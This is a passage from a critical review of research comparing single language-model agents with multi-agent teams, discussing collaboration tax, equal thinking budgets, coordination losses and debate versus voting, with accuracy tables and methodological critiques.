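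Ao and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the prediction about exogenous signals. They invented 200 entities with made-up attributes and asked GPT-4.1-mini about them. The model was right 24.3% of the time without help, about the same as guessing, and 82.7% of the time with a tool that looked up the entities. It could not have learned these facts in training, so the gain must come from the new signal. But almost any theory would predict that looking up an unknown fact helps. The remaining 17 points are the agent's own errors, and some may be cases in which it never used the tool, since it was told only that it could use it.

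On the MMLU questions, a Wikipedia search tool did not improve accuracy. A single agent scored 87.2% with the tool and 90.7% without it. Ao and colleagues infer that the model already knew what Wikipedia could tell it. However, the prompt without the tool asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the prompt with the tool asked only for the letter of the answer, so the drop may reflect less reasoning. In another design, two specialists reported to a third agent, which scored 89.8% whether both specialists searched Wikipedia or one searched a database of research papers instead. Varying the sources made no difference, perhaps because the model could already answer about nine in ten questions correctly and had little left to look up.

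### Two agents with half a puzzle each

The later agents in a relay cannot ask for information they lack. Sun and colleagues instead let two copies of a model talk for up to 50 exchanges. Each copy held a different part of a puzzle, and neither part was enough to find the answer. They define the collaboration tax as the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of the pair.

The 32 tasks fall into three families: spatial tasks such as solving a maze, relational tasks such as tracing a family tree, and constraint tasks such as scheduling meetings. Sun and colleagues ran each task 50 times with each of 11 models and scored the answers from 0 to 1. On average, the pair scored 28% lower than the single agent. The loss was 44% on spatial tasks, 24% on relational tasks and 15% on constraint tasks. The weakest models lost about half their score, and stronger models lost less.

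The most useful control gave both parts to one agent, in the same form in which the pair received them.

| Tasks | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both parts | Two agents, one part each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent given both parts of the puzzle has the same evidence as the pair and, like the pair, has to merge two partial views. It scored nearly as well as an agent given the whole puzzle, so merging the views is not the main difficulty. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to share the work.

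This comes much closer to testing communication loss than the exam relay does, but the channel didn't force the agents to lose information. The maps in the published examples are seven by seven, so each agent could have copied its whole part into its first message. An ideal pair would have done that and matched the single agent. The tax therefore measures how badly models choose, read and check messages when they could convey everything.

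The transcripts show some of the ways this happens. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls in its part of a street map. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around walls that did not exist. In a logic puzzle, two GPT-4o-mini agents took turns announcing clues, never asked each other for a specific fact, and got 1 of 12 entries right.

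Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to name the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write down the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute a proposed answer before accepting it. These instructions closed 38% of the gap (95% interval: 24% to 52%). The models and the evidence they were given stayed the same, so the result is good reason to think that the way agents talk causes part of the loss. But the instructions also made agents do more work, and the text per run grew by more than 40%. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the average score rose by 0.079 in the main analysis but by only 0.037 in a separate comparison over 31 tasks.

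In a few cases the tax was negative. On constraint tasks, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents did better than a single Sonnet 4.5 agent that saw the whole puzzle, and the same was true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sun and colleagues prove that the tax cannot be negative if the single agent makes the best possible use of what it sees, so the single agents in these cases evidently used the information less well than they could have.

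The single agent could revise its answer once, to compensate for the pair's repeated passes over an answer. This revision raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.046 and hardly changed the scores of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Dropping it would therefore reduce the tax for Claude. Sun and colleagues argue that dropping it would, if anything, widen the tax, which seems to be a slip.

Pairs that combined a strong model with a weak one did better than one might expect. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents scored 0.87 and two GPT-4.1-nano agents scored 0.35, but a pair with one of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. Sun and colleagues tested only three mixed pairs, all with the same weak model.

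### Equal thinking budgets

Teams usually use more computation than a single agent, which can hide a communication loss. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave both the same budget of *thinking tokens*, which a model generates for intermediate reasoning before it answers.

For their theoretical argument, Tran and Kiela apply the simulation behind the dominance theorem to error rates. The guarantee doesn't hold if the single agent can use only a degraded version of its context, so they expected teams to catch up with the single agent as its context got worse.

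The experiments used four models and two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence, FRAMES and the four-step questions of MuSiQue. The main team, called Sequential, has a planner that divides the question into steps, an agent for each step, and an aggregator that writes the final answer. The other teams split the question into parallel subtasks, assign roles such as solver and skeptic, debate, or pick the best of several independent answers. The table shows average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set.

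| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
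| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the highest average, but at 10,000 tokens three of the five teams are within a point of it. Only the sequential design stays about 4 points behind. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, however, debate beats the plain single agent at every budget, by 3 to 10 points. Prompting the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering cuts this lead to 3 points or less from 500 tokens up.

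At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela set this budget aside because it leaves too little room for useful reasoning. Much of the teams' lead also appears to come from using more computation. The Sequential team was about 2 points ahead with the two open-weight models, but almost 13 points ahead with the two Gemini models, which can exceed their thinking budget. On FRAMES, where the lead was largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 thinking tokens as a single agent and 281 as a team.

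The budget was a ceiling, and single agents usually stopped well below it. At high budgets, this difference in token use strengthens the case for the single agent. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single Qwen3 agent used about 1,460 and was right 27.1% of the time, while the debating team used about 4,470 and was right 24.4% of the time.

These results agree with the dominance theorem but hardly test it. In the Sequential team, every agent that worked on a step could read the question, the plan and all earlier outputs, and the aggregator could read the question too. An ideal aggregator could have ignored the messages and answered by itself, so the theory allows a tie at every budget. The gap measures how well a model reasons when its reasoning is split among several calls.

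One part of the error analysis concerns lost information. Among 1,175 MuSiQue questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the Sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer had appeared somewhere in the team's thinking but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same kind of mistake in 9 of the 72. If neither system had dropped an answer it had found, the single agent's lead would have shrunk from 52 questions to 38, so dropped answers account for about a quarter of the lead. The rest came from questions on which the correct answer never appeared in the team's thinking, often because the team started reasoning about other people and places.

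Tran and Kiela tested degraded contexts using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. They corrupted the text in four ways, and replacing a share of the tokens with random ones produced the clearest reversal.

| Share replaced | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Masking 70% of the words also put the team ahead, by about 1 point. Deleting 70% of the words or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences left the single agent ahead. The predicted reversal therefore occurred in only two of the four tests, and only under the heaviest corruption.

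The corruption also affected only the model's own thinking and left the question intact, whereas in the ledger experiment the context grew with the task itself. The team's accuracy barely changed as the corruption increased, possibly because each agent wrote a short output after its scrambled thinking, and the next agent received that output clean. The single agent had no such intermediate record. The result suggests that writing down interim findings protects against muddled reasoning, and a single agent could also write them down.

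Tran and Kiela repeated the main comparison on MuSiQue with five versions of Gemini and no limit on thinking. The newest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a Sequential team. The two systems were also within half a point of each other with three other versions, but the single agent led by 4 points with Gemini 2 Flash. Stronger models improved both systems about equally, so there is no sign on these questions that better models make dividing the work either worthwhile or more harmful.

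### Equal tools across six benchmarks

Question answering leaves out much of what agents do in practice, such as browsing, running programs and reacting to the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on such tasks in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. In the teams, agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked to one another as equals, or combined the last two arrangements.

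The effect of a team depended heavily on the task. Central coordination raised performance on financial analysis by 80.8% relative to a single agent, and peer-to-peer exchange improved web browsing by 9.2%. On a game that requires planning a sequence of steps, every team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax" that arises because agents have to compress the shared context into messages. Their results suggest that compression isn't the only cause of the losses, since the 70% loss occurred with independent agents, which exchange no messages before the system combines their outputs. A more likely cause of that loss, which Kim and colleagues also mention, is that splitting a fixed budget among several agents leaves each too little to plan with.

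The gain on financial analysis is also consistent with the dominance theorem. Agents with identical tools can still look up different things, so a team may gather more evidence than a single agent. Ao and colleagues require equal exogenous signals for a fair comparison of designs, and equal access to tools does not guarantee them.

The study's best-known result is that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent is right more than about 45% of the time. Part of the explanation, as with the similar pattern that Xie and colleagues found, is that a good agent has less room to improve. The statistical model behind this threshold explains about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. They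 report that it correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of cases on two benchmarks of programming and computer use.

That figure should be compared with the 72% accuracy of always predicting that the team has no benefit. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) extracted 18 comparisons from the study for the same two benchmarks, and the team was ahead in only five.

### More samples, more thinking or more agents

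A debate among five agents over three rounds makes 15 calls to a model. If it beats a single call, the messages may have helped, but so may the extra attempts or reasoning. To separate these effects, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes attributing a gain to communication only if the team beats a system without communication that used at least as many resources. If a system without communication does at least as well with no more resources, communication provided no gain under this rule.

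In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate on average beat a single answer but lost to a plain vote over the debaters' own opening answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline that used several answers, such as a vote. The team did not beat the stronger baseline in 53 of these comparisons. Across all comparisons with baselines that used several answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and failed to lead in 74%. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so these numbers do not represent the field as a whole. They also include data from Tran and Kiela and from Kim and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm those results.

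The audit also classifies Tran and Kiela's Sequential design as extended thinking by one agent, because each step continues the same line of work with access to the question. Excluding that design moves the teams' average in the audited part of their study from 0.7 points behind the single agent to 0.2 points ahead. The teams' large lead at 100 tokens raises that average considerably, but the conclusion that single agents are better still depends partly on whether Sequential counts as a team.

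Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran new tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Debate among five copies of the model gave the right answer 56.7% of the time using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent answers was right 58.1% of the time using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that debate is more than 3.5 percentage points better than voting.

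One control replaced every message in the debate with one from a different question. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than with the real messages. This tests the role of the messages more directly than comparing designs does, because the agents and rounds stayed the same and the token counts were roughly equal. The theory predicts that messages add no information about the answer under common evidence, and here they improved accuracy only slightly. But the debate made errors more alike, with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

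Messages should matter far more when the agents hold different evidence. In a further test, five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria, which together favoured the right one. The table shows the results for 200 questions.

| System | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |
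| Vote among five agents, no messages | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 answers, no messages | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 34,819 | 24.8% |

Adding votes lowered accuracy because most answers favoured the wrong candidate, and a larger vote was more likely to reflect that majority. Debate was more accurate than the vote on a nearly equal budget, but debate with irrelevant messages was more accurate still. Random guessing would have scored 25%. In exploratory runs, agents that favoured the wrong candidate changed their answers only 4.4% of the time when four others agreed with them, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. The irrelevant messages also used more tokens, so the comparison between the two debates is not exact, but it suggests that much of debate's lead over the vote came from making agents more willing to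 change their answers, not from informing them.

This is close to a direct test of communication loss. Together, the agents had everything the single agent needed to reach 92.5%, but they scored about 74 points lower when they had to share that evidence through messages. Only 6% of questions had every agent mention all the private criteria it had seen, so much of the evidence never entered the conversation. The agents also made poor use of what they did share, and the test does not separate the two causes. In a small trial with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B, the debating team got none of 50 questions right, while a single agent with all the evidence got all 50 right. About 94% of the debaters' text was private thinking that their partners could not read.
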